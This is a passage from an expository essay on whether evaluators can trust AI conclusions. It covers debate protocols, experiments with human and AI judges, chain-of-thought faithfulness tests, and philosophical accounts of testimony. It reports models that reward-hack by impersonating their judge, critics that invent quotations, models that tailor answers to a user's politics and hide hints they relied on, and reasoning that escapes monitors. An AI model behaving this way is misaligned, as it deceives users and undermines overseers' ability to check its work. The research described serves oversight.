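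In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a way around the problem, but it required the AIs to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. That gives up debate's main attraction, which is that the judge and the debaters can skip most of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. Next, Alice divides that subclaim further, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim from the one Bob gave before, and Alice predicted the direction of the change, Alice gains and Bob loses. In the last round, a person judges the remaining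 subclaim directly, and Alice receives

**a × (h − p)**

Here p is Bob's probability that the subclaim is true, and h is 1 if the person judges it true and 0 otherwise. a is 1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right.

In the example of the large number, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and still give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. These claims are consistent if exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and each is equally likely to be the one. Suppose the judge can check a range straight away, and Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Alice gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so the average gain is zero. Alice could do better only by knowing where the factor is.

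Alice also receives a reward at the start that depends on agreeing with Bob's estimate of the original claim. If Alice cannot find errors in Bob's probabilities, this is her only reliable reward, and the best way to earn it is to answer correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her other gains close to zero on average without using vastly more computing than she does. The computing Bob needs grows quickly with the number of subclaims, by a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Alice therefore has to divide claims into only a few parts at a time.

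An honest Alice can win under two further assumptions, that she knows the right answer to every subclaim and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Critics would have to overturn two of the eight to remove the majority. If they overturned two at random, each of the eight would have a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion would change with probability 1, which is 4 × 1/4, so ρ is 4.

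A proof with a thousand essential steps is far less stable. Each step might have only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong even though the proof always contains an error, in which case ρ is 1,000. If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol may reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and use probabilities for the rest.

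A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. The corrected theorem concerns average payoffs over many questions. It gives developers reason to expect training to reward correct answers, but an evaluator cannot use it to conclude that the judge will be right about a particular question. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first end-to-end test of the protocol with language models. They set the rewards according to the theory's assumptions, but still present the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

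### Debates before human judges

Experiments on ordinary debates from 2022 to 2024 had mixed results. The first experiments found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that debate worked better than consultancy when debaters could quote from a story the judge could not see. The benefits were less consistent when nothing was hidden from the judge, as in much of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used AI judges. Debate may have helped when the story was hidden mainly because the judges could read the quotations.

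Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. They wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, on each of ten scientific topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

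Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the main experiment, they then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for a different statement in at most 100 words a turn. In the debate about supersonic flights, one copy pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. In consultancy, participants could question one copy of Claude, which defended the true statement for some people and the false one for others. Everyone then chose again.

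| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. With 92 participants, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so chance alone could explain that score. Participants also started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would probably have produced about half of the improvement. Those who began with a false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, which is still below 50%.

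The changes of mind are more encouraging. Readers of the debates gave up only 4 of their 38 correct answers, whereas they would have given up about half by guessing at random. In consultancy, people gave up 18 of 41 correct answers and still became more confident.

The highest score, 65.3%, came from weighted voting. Carro and colleagues took people from three of the experiments, sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and weighted each vote in proportion to the person's confidence. The same method applied to their first answers gave 45.8%. But the researchers formed the groups afterwards, so the members never voted together. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups, and their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after).

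The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew many of the facts and so had little to learn from a debate. In another test, they instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold true beliefs and others to hold false ones, then had them deliberate in groups of three. In these panels, a false answer was no harder to defend than a true one. A copy that alone was right gave up its answer 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone was wrong corrected itself 17.7% of the time.

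### When a critic helps an AI judge

An AI judge may do better if it can check the debaters' claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger AI proposed a solution, another copy of it, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. Developers could use such verdicts as reward labels, which determine the answers a model is trained to repeat. If the judge approved a wrong answer, the model would then be trained to make the same mistake.

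The baseline was consultancy, in which the stronger AI defended its own solution with no critic. The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Stronger AI and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
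|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an evaluator can use problems with known answers to test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

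The critic's first statement accounted for almost all the improvement. In the pairs that benefited, further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. In June 2026 the researchers added a mathematics test and reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improves on consultancy once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

### Stronger debaters and exploited judges

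An evaluator will most want help when the AI is much more capable than the judge, but the figures are worse in those cases. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap in Elo points, the chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time. They had AI models play debate and three other games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, then used the results to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed. Their estimates allow for chains of oversight, in which each trusted AI checks a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer.

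With a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. But a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time in a debate, while random play almost never wins the other games. The judge's advantage over guessing was therefore only 1.7 percentage points, and it shrank as the gap grew. A more hopeful result came from a set of questions about common misconceptions, where more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge.

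Those models had not trained against the judge. An AI that trains against its judge may learn to win approval without being right, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. With no critic, the model learned to add remarks to its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training. The judge approved a growing share of its answers even as its accuracy fell.

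Training a critic alongside the model largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without a critic it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts produced 77.3% accuracy, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weaker judge.

Critics can exploit judges too. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, which also made it harder for a critic to explain a subtle mistake. They think training for debate without some such restriction will probably produce AIs that exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them.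 Letting the first AI reply made this judge more accurate, but had made no difference with the stronger judge.

### The likelihood ratio of a verdict

If a judge choosing between two answers is equally accurate whichever one is right, the likelihood ratio of the verdict is the judge's accuracy divided by the judge's error rate.

| Verdict | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One person after consultancy | 48.8% | 0.95 |
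| An AI judge 400 Elo points behind, as Engels and colleagues estimate | 51.7% | 1.1 |
| One person after a debate | 57.6% | 1.4 |
| Three people, with votes weighted by confidence | 65.3% | 1.9 |
| One person who is at least 85% confident after a debate | 75.0% | 3.0 |

A ratio of 1.4 raises the probability of a conclusion from 50% to 58%, or from 1% to about 1.4%. By comparison, ten rounds of Freivalds's test have a ratio of at least 1,024. The 75% in the last row comes from a larger group that includes people from the discussion experiments, and only 28% of them were that confident.

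People who remember their answer from before a debate can learn more by considering whether the debate changed it. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first changed their answer (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who were right (11%). People who were wrong were therefore about 3.3 times as likely to change their answer (a likelihood ratio of 3.3). Someone who was 60% sure of their first answer and then changed it should think the first answer about 69% likely to be wrong. Only four people changed from right to wrong, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 9. After consultancy the ratio was 0.93, so a change of mind after hearing a single AI was almost no evidence of whether the first answer had been wrong.

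These ratios may not hold for other debaters. The copies of Claude followed instructions to argue for a statement, and nobody had trained them to persuade those particular judges. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, the same judge's approval became weaker evidence of a right answer as training went on. A ratio measured before such training would overstate how strongly the judge's approval supports an answer afterwards.

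## Does an AI's own explanation give a reason to accept its conclusion?

People who consult an AI usually get an explanation, though most don't have a second AI to argue against it. Suppose a doctor asks an AI what caused a patient's rash. The AI attributes the rash to a new antibiotic and explains that it appeared two days after the first dose. The doctor could take this as a report of how the AI reached its answer, which would be false if the AI had copied a guess from the referral letter. The doctor could also take it as an argument, in which case the timing would support the diagnosis even if the AI had copied the diagnosis from the letter.

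### Planting a hint

Most current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test faithfulness, they plant something that changes the answer and check whether it appears in the chain of thought.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If a model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced its answer. Another AI, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of 10,276 switches, but the rate varied with the hint.

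| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A label in the question's data gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

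The rate also varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more open.

These rates limit what an evaluator can learn when a model does not mention a hint. The average model is at most 3.3 times as likely to leave the hint out if it had no influence as if it did (1 ÷ 0.303). The maximum is 9.9 for the model that most often mentions hints that influenced it, and 1.7 for the model that does so least often.

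People who read only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparisons. In 2025 Anthropic researchers had reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit or the judge applied a looser standard. In a later replication, Redwood Research found that an older Claude model detected much less acknowledgement than a newer one in the same texts.

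The replication covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely acknowledged it. The judge may have missed some admissions, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release only summaries of their newest models' reasoning. All 30 models were less likely to acknowledge a right hint than a wrong one, typically by 34 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because models sometimes solved the question themselves on a second try. The gap shrank to 19 points when the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer without help.

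### Influences an AI finds for itself

An AI agent that uses tools to read files and messages may pick up influences that its user never sees, whereas a hint in the question is easy to notice. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. In one scenario, the model helps with a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and comes across evidence of the user's politics. The evidence appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

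When their answers matched the user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to have written that they were tailoring the answer if the evidence of that preference came from a tool rather than the user's message, or if they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them more open about tailoring. Asking them to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about evidence in the user's message.

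Gema and colleagues also asked another AI, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect the tailoring. When it read the conversation, the answer and the reasoning, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The reasoning added at most 0.019 to the score, so GPT-5.6-Luna detected the tailoring almost as well from the conversation and answer alone.

### Leaving something out

An explanation can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests fail to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A neural network performs too many calculations at once for any short text to report them all.

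Researchers replaced each explanation that had failed the hint test with three dots and asked the model for its answer again. If the answer changed, it had depended at least partly on the explanation. In one setting, this happened for 60% of the explanations. A hint can also influence an answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it, for example by changing which facts the model considers.

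Zaman and Srivastava then had small models explain the same answers many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Google's Gemma model mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single explanations were merely incomplete. However, a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its explanations would reach about the same figure, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra explanations made little difference when the hint was a label in the data or a pattern of black squares.

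This argument is a good reason not to call every omission a deception, but it is less helpful to the evaluator. A doctor who reads one explanation needs to know that the AI relied on the referral letter, regardless of what 15 other explanations might have mentioned.

Asking the AI afterwards may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted reasons into a model's chain of thought. One inserted passage was an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. Models followed such reasons without disclosing them.

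### Reasoning that people cannot read

A faithful chain of thought is useful only if someone can understand it. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reads the unedited reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to GeekPark's *人类，越来越难理解AI* (2026), Schoen found that words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" became much more common as training went on. Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their English meaning a third of the time and are otherwise unclear. A model might write "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then continue calculating. Schoen thinks this happens because nothing in training pushes the reasoning to stay in standard English.

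Models can also reason without writing anything meaningful. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that giving models meaningless filler text before they answered made many of them more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. A language model performs computation on each piece of text it processes, so filler allows more computation before the answer, none of which appears in words.

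Unwritten reasoning may be becoming more common. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. The study attributes this partly to design choices and the cost of generating long texts. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

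### Explanations as arguments

If an AI's explanation contains a good argument that the evaluator can judge, it gives a reason to accept the conclusion, whether or not it accurately describes how the AI got there. For example, the factors 89 and 97 prove that 8,633 is not prime, even if the AI made up its account of how it found them.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI's advice only insofar as it lets them verify that the advice is correct. They offered this to explain why, in earlier experiments, people using an AI with explanations rarely did better than both people alone and the AI alone. If an AI claims to have solved a maze, a line drawn from the entrance to the exit lets anyone check the claim. A heat map of the parts of the maze that most influenced the AI would not let them check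 it, even if the map were perfectly faithful. A heat map on a CT scan can show a radiologist where the AI found signs of cancer, but the radiologist still has to work out whether there is a tumour there.

People can also mistake being persuaded by a fluent explanation for having checked it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether factual claims were true. Some read explanations from ChatGPT, while others read passages retrieved by a search system. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the people with explanations were faster. But they tended to believe an explanation even when it was wrong. Showing arguments on both sides reduced this over-reliance, though people who saw them still did no better than those with search results.

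Training a model with human feedback, which teaches it to produce answers that people rate highly, can make the problem worse. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which this training made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After the training, people with a few minutes to check each answer were more likely to approve wrong ones, by about 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 points on programming problems.

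Those models are now old, but people who questioned Claude Opus 4.5 in Carro and colleagues' consultancy experiment also became more confident without becoming more accurate. But Claude defended the wrong answer to some of them, so the result does not show how often ordinary explanations mislead people.

An AI checker can be misled too. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. With only the actions, a finding of no violation was therefore at most 5.3 times as likely when there was no violation as when there was one. With the reasoning as well, it was at most 2.0 times as likely. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or explained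 why the checker did worse with the reasoning. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed.

### Why good writing stopped being evidence

How well someone explained a result used to be some evidence of whether it was right. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao said that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible writer and would emphasise the wrong things. An editor could therefore learn something about a proof before checking any of it. "But AI has broken that signal," Tao said, because its answers look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

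Expert-sounding writing was a sign of expertise because people learned to write that way while learning the subject. Someone who knew which step of a proof was difficult had usually spent a long time on the mathematics. Language models learn to write like experts from enormous amounts of expert writing, and they can write this way even about a proof they have got wrong.

The odds formula shows what the editor has lost. Suppose one in ten proofs sent to a journal is correct, and that in the past 80% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones were well written. Good writing then had a likelihood ratio of 4:

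**1/9 × 0.80/0.20 = 4/9**

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of about 31%, so a well-written proof deserved more attention than the average submission. Now suppose that AI writes the submissions and 95% of both kinds are well written:

**1/9 × 0.95/0.95 = 1/9**

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 10%. Any explanation that is as persuasive for false claims as for true ones likewise leaves the probability unchanged. The evaluator may feel much surer after reading it but has no more reason to accept the claim. If an AI writes more persuasively when it is wrong, perhaps because training has rewarded it for hiding mistakes, the ratio falls below 1, and a persuasive explanation should make the evaluator less confident.

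This applies only to how convincing the explanation seems. The editor can still check a particular step of the proof, and correct proofs are more likely than incorrect ones to pass that check.

### Training an AI to write for a weaker checker

Developers could also try to make an AI's explanations evidence for its conclusions again by training it to write explanations that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first found that rewarding a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow.

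The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger model earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played the "helpful prover" and incorrect when it played the "sneaky prover". The researchers retrained the verifier after each round, so it learned to catch the sneaky prover's latest errors, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that a harder-to-fool verifier would accept.

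As training went on, people with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their judgements, but they became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The training made honest explanations clearer and also produced a model better at fooling people, so an evaluator relies on the developer to have trained the helpful prover for honesty and supplied the right version. The training also required known answers to decide which solutions to reward, and school mathematics has them.

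*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes testing whether a weaker model can follow a stronger model's reasoning by giving it the first part and seeing whether it can continue successfully. It combines this test with measures of length, repetition and how often the reasoning changes direction. Such a test could identify reasoning full of private vocabulary, but a reader who can continue an argument may still be unable to find a mistake in it.

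### Audit trails

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask for explanations that someone could prove wrong. On request, an AI would supply an audit trail of its evidence, the tools it used and how it decided which sources to rely on. It would also state how much weight it gave conflicting evidence and what would invalidate its conclusion. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

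An AI that advises a government to refuse a ceasefire might report that the enemy has moved three brigades to the border, cite a dated satellite image, and add that its advice would change if the brigades withdrew. Officials could examine the image and watch the border. If the image showed empty barracks, they would have a reason not to accept the advice. They could not have found such a reason if the AI had said only that the enemy was acting in bad faith.

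An audit trail is more trustworthy where it does not rely on the AI's description of what it did. Marchal and colleagues propose one such record: when one AI agent consults another, the system should log the exact question, its purpose and the signed reply in a form that nobody can alter. The weights the AI reports giving to different pieces of evidence do rely on its description, and may be no more faithful than a chain of thought. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models often produce plausible explanations for answers that were already determined. They hope that researchers will eventually be able to check such explanations against the computation inside the network.

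They also acknowledge that people may ignore a complicated explanation, or trust the system more simply because it gave one. They suggest letting readers open the evidence behind any claim they want to check, which would at least spare them from reading everything.

An evaluator can already test some explanations by changing the question, as the hint experiments did. The doctor could delete the guess from the referral letter and ask about the rash again several times, because an AI's answers can vary by chance. If the AI usually blames the antibiotic when the guess is there and rarely does when it is missing, the guess was influencing the answer, even if the explanation didn't mention it. If the diagnosis stays the same, the doctor can rule out that influence but still has to judge whether a rash two days after the first dose is good evidence of a reaction.

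## Can an AI's word be taken as testimony?

A doctor who cannot judge the AI's argument about the rash still knows that the AI blamed the antibiotic. If a colleague had given the same diagnosis, the doctor might reasonably have believed it on the colleague's word alone. Philosophers disagree about why people may rely on one another's word, and the reason affects whether they may also rely on an AI's.

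### Two views of human testimony

Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two versions. Global reductionists require evidence that people's reports are generally true. Local reductionists, such as Elizabeth Fricker, require evidence that this speaker is reliable about this topic on this occasion. For example, you may believe a friend who reports having a new puppy because the friend has told you about other pets that you later saw.

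Critics reply that nobody has personally checked enough reports about medicine or history to show that testimony is generally reliable. Its reliability also varies by topic, since people are usually right about their own taste in music but less often about politics. The local version avoids both problems but seems too demanding. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to a hotel has almost no evidence about the stranger, and a three-year-old has little evidence that parents tell the truth, yet both seem justified in believing what they hear.

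Non-reductionists, including Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, think that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Burge extends this view to machines in his argument about computer proofs. Critics say the view would make people gullible, because it seems to let a reader who knows nothing about an anonymous blogger believe what the blogger writes.

Goldman points out in *Experts* (2001) that what a hearer learns about the speaker matters on either view. Someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed may be justified in believing a bystander's description of the passing traffic, until they open their eyes and see that the bystander is wearing a blindfold. An AI that summarises a document it never opened is much like that bystander, but its user may have no way to find out that it didn't open the document.

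Goldman also tentatively suggests that children may have more evidence about testimony than critics assume. When an adult mentions a cat, the child can usually see both the cat and the adult looking at it, and so can learn that people tend to talk about things they are in a position to know. Someone talking to a chatbot rarely gets this kind of evidence.

### The alien's diary

Jennifer Lackey designed her story of the alien's diary as a counterexample to non-reductionism. Perrine quotes it in full in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*. Sam is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop a book. It looks like a diary and appears to be in English, and Sam reads on the first page that tigers have eaten some of the aliens who were exploring Earth. He believes it. The report is true, its author is reliable and the language really is English, but Sam knows nothing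 about these aliens or their planet.

Lackey thinks Sam's belief is irrational. These aliens may normally deceive one another. They may speak "Twenglish", which looks like English but uses "not" to affirm things. What looks like a diary may be their equivalent of science fiction. Sam has no evidence for any of these possibilities, and therefore apparently no defeater, but he can't rule them out either. Lackey concludes that a hearer needs some positive reasons as well as a reliable speaker.

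Perrine replies that Sam does have a defeater. Sam knows many ways testimony can go wrong, and he knows he has never dealt with an alien before, so he ought to doubt the diary. He needs both pieces of knowledge to have this defeater. If Sam had found the book without seeing who dropped it, he would have assumed a human wrote it and could have learned about the tigers from it. A four-year-old who saw the alien could also have learned about them, because a child that young knows too little about lies and misunderstandings to doubt the diary.

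Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, finds Perrine's reply one-sided. Sam has learned from other people both how testimony fails and how often it succeeds, but Perrine applies to aliens only what Sam learned about failure. Malagutti argues that only Burge's version of non-reductionism, which does not depend on experience, can answer Lackey.

An AI that learned English from people's writing is less foreign than the alien in one respect, because it is unlikely to use "not" to mean "yes". Lackey's other two worries are harder to dismiss. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that such a model inherits the products of people's testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of a source, where a claim came from, or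 the reasons to doubt it. For example, a model might learn to write like a careful historian but not retain which archive a claim came from.

The paper also discusses Ruyant's proposal that a chatbot's outputs are props in a game of make-believe. On this view, a sentence can be correct within the game but false about the world. This is very close to Lackey's worry that the diary is science fiction.

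Unlike Sam, the evaluator has also heard a good deal about chatbots, including that they can state falsehoods fluently. If Perrine is right about Sam, this knowledge gives the evaluator an even more definite reason for doubt. To overcome it, the evaluator needs evidence that this AI is reliable on this kind of question, which a local reductionist would have asked for from the start. The two views therefore lead to similar practical advice about AI, even though they differ on strangers and parents.

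### Speaker or instrument?

Martin Kusch raised a different doubt about Lackey's story, asking whether Sam may regard the alien as capable of testifying at all. The same question arises for AI. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) reports that different philosophers have required a testifier to believe what they say, to intend something by saying it, or to take responsibility for it. Lackey and Fricker both conclude that machines cannot testify. If they are right, a chatbot's answer is more like a thermometer reading than a colleague's testimony.

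The philosopher Ernest Sosa set out two conditions for relying on an instrument. It must actually be reliable in the circumstances, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as its past results or someone else's recommendation. This suits REDMOD well, because a doctor can rely on its flags on the basis of people's tests and doesn't need to ask whether it is sincere.

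The comparison with instruments suits a chatbot less well. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker can state the likely error. A chatbot answers questions about rashes, tax law and medieval history, so a single figure for its reliability would mean little, as would a single figure for human testimony in general. Ori Freiman has also objected that accounts of instruments deal with mechanisms and readings, not with the meaning of sentences.

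People treat chatbots differently from instruments such as thermometers. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that they argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. But people might be wrong to behave this way. When a chatbot replies "You're right, I was mistaken", it may have corrected an error or merely agreed with the user.

Iizuka proposes classifying beliefs by how the recipient takes the AI's output, rather than by what the AI is. Recipients treat the AI as a testifier if they take its answer at face value, and as an instrument if they interpret it, as when someone sees a clock showing 1:55:06 and concludes only that it is about five to two.

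A recipient can also filter what an AI produces. If a proportion *a* of its outputs are true, and the recipient correctly recognises true and false outputs with probability *b*, the proportion of accepted outputs that are true is

**ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))**

In Iizuka's example, only 60% of the outputs are true, but the recipient filters them with 90% accuracy, so about 93% of the accepted outputs are true. An evaluator who cannot check the reasoning may filter less accurately. If the evaluator can only guess, accuracy is 50% and the proportion of accepted outputs that are true falls to 60%. If false answers are more persuasive than true ones and accuracy is 40%, the proportion falls to 50%, and the evaluator would do better to accept everything. Iizuka acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the filters people developed for one another work on AI.

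Other philosophers would widen the idea of testimony. Freiman places AI output between human speech and instrument readings and calls it "quasi-testimony". *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) defends "technological testimony" and argues that Freiman's middle category is unnecessary. Billy Wheeler has suggested that a machine can testify if it is able to deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted in 2024 that ordinary chatbots could do this. Since then, researchers have trained models to act on a secret and deny knowing it, so some models seem to meet Wheeler's condition. However, the ability to deceive is hardly a reason to believe a model. If such a model announces a theorem that no human has proved, an evaluator could call the announcement testimony and still not know whether to accept it.

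On another view, the testimony belongs to human experts and the AI only reports it. Edward Mark presented this view at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). On his account, a language model can reliably report what some speaker would say in reply to a question. A person is justified in believing a claim on this basis if the speaker is an authority on the subject and asserts the claim in some utterance, and if the model reliably reports what the speaker means and the person justifiably believes that it does.

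This works well for the usual dose of a common drug, where there are experts to report, but badly for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Before Alpöge and Claude produced the proof, no expert could assert the hypothesis as a theorem, so there was no testimony for a model to pass on. A model could instead report what an expert would say after reading all 17 million lines, but to know that this report was correct, an evaluator would already need some other way to know that the proof was right.

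John Greco suggested at the same conference that different accounts may suit different technologies. For example, REDMOD could be an instrument, and a chatbot that repeats a textbook could be a reporter. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) proposes reasoning about AIs as if they were human testifiers, while keeping track of the differences, without redefining testimony. An evaluator can then ask useful questions about an AI that we already ask about human experts, without first deciding whether the AI has intentions.

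### The chain of accountable people

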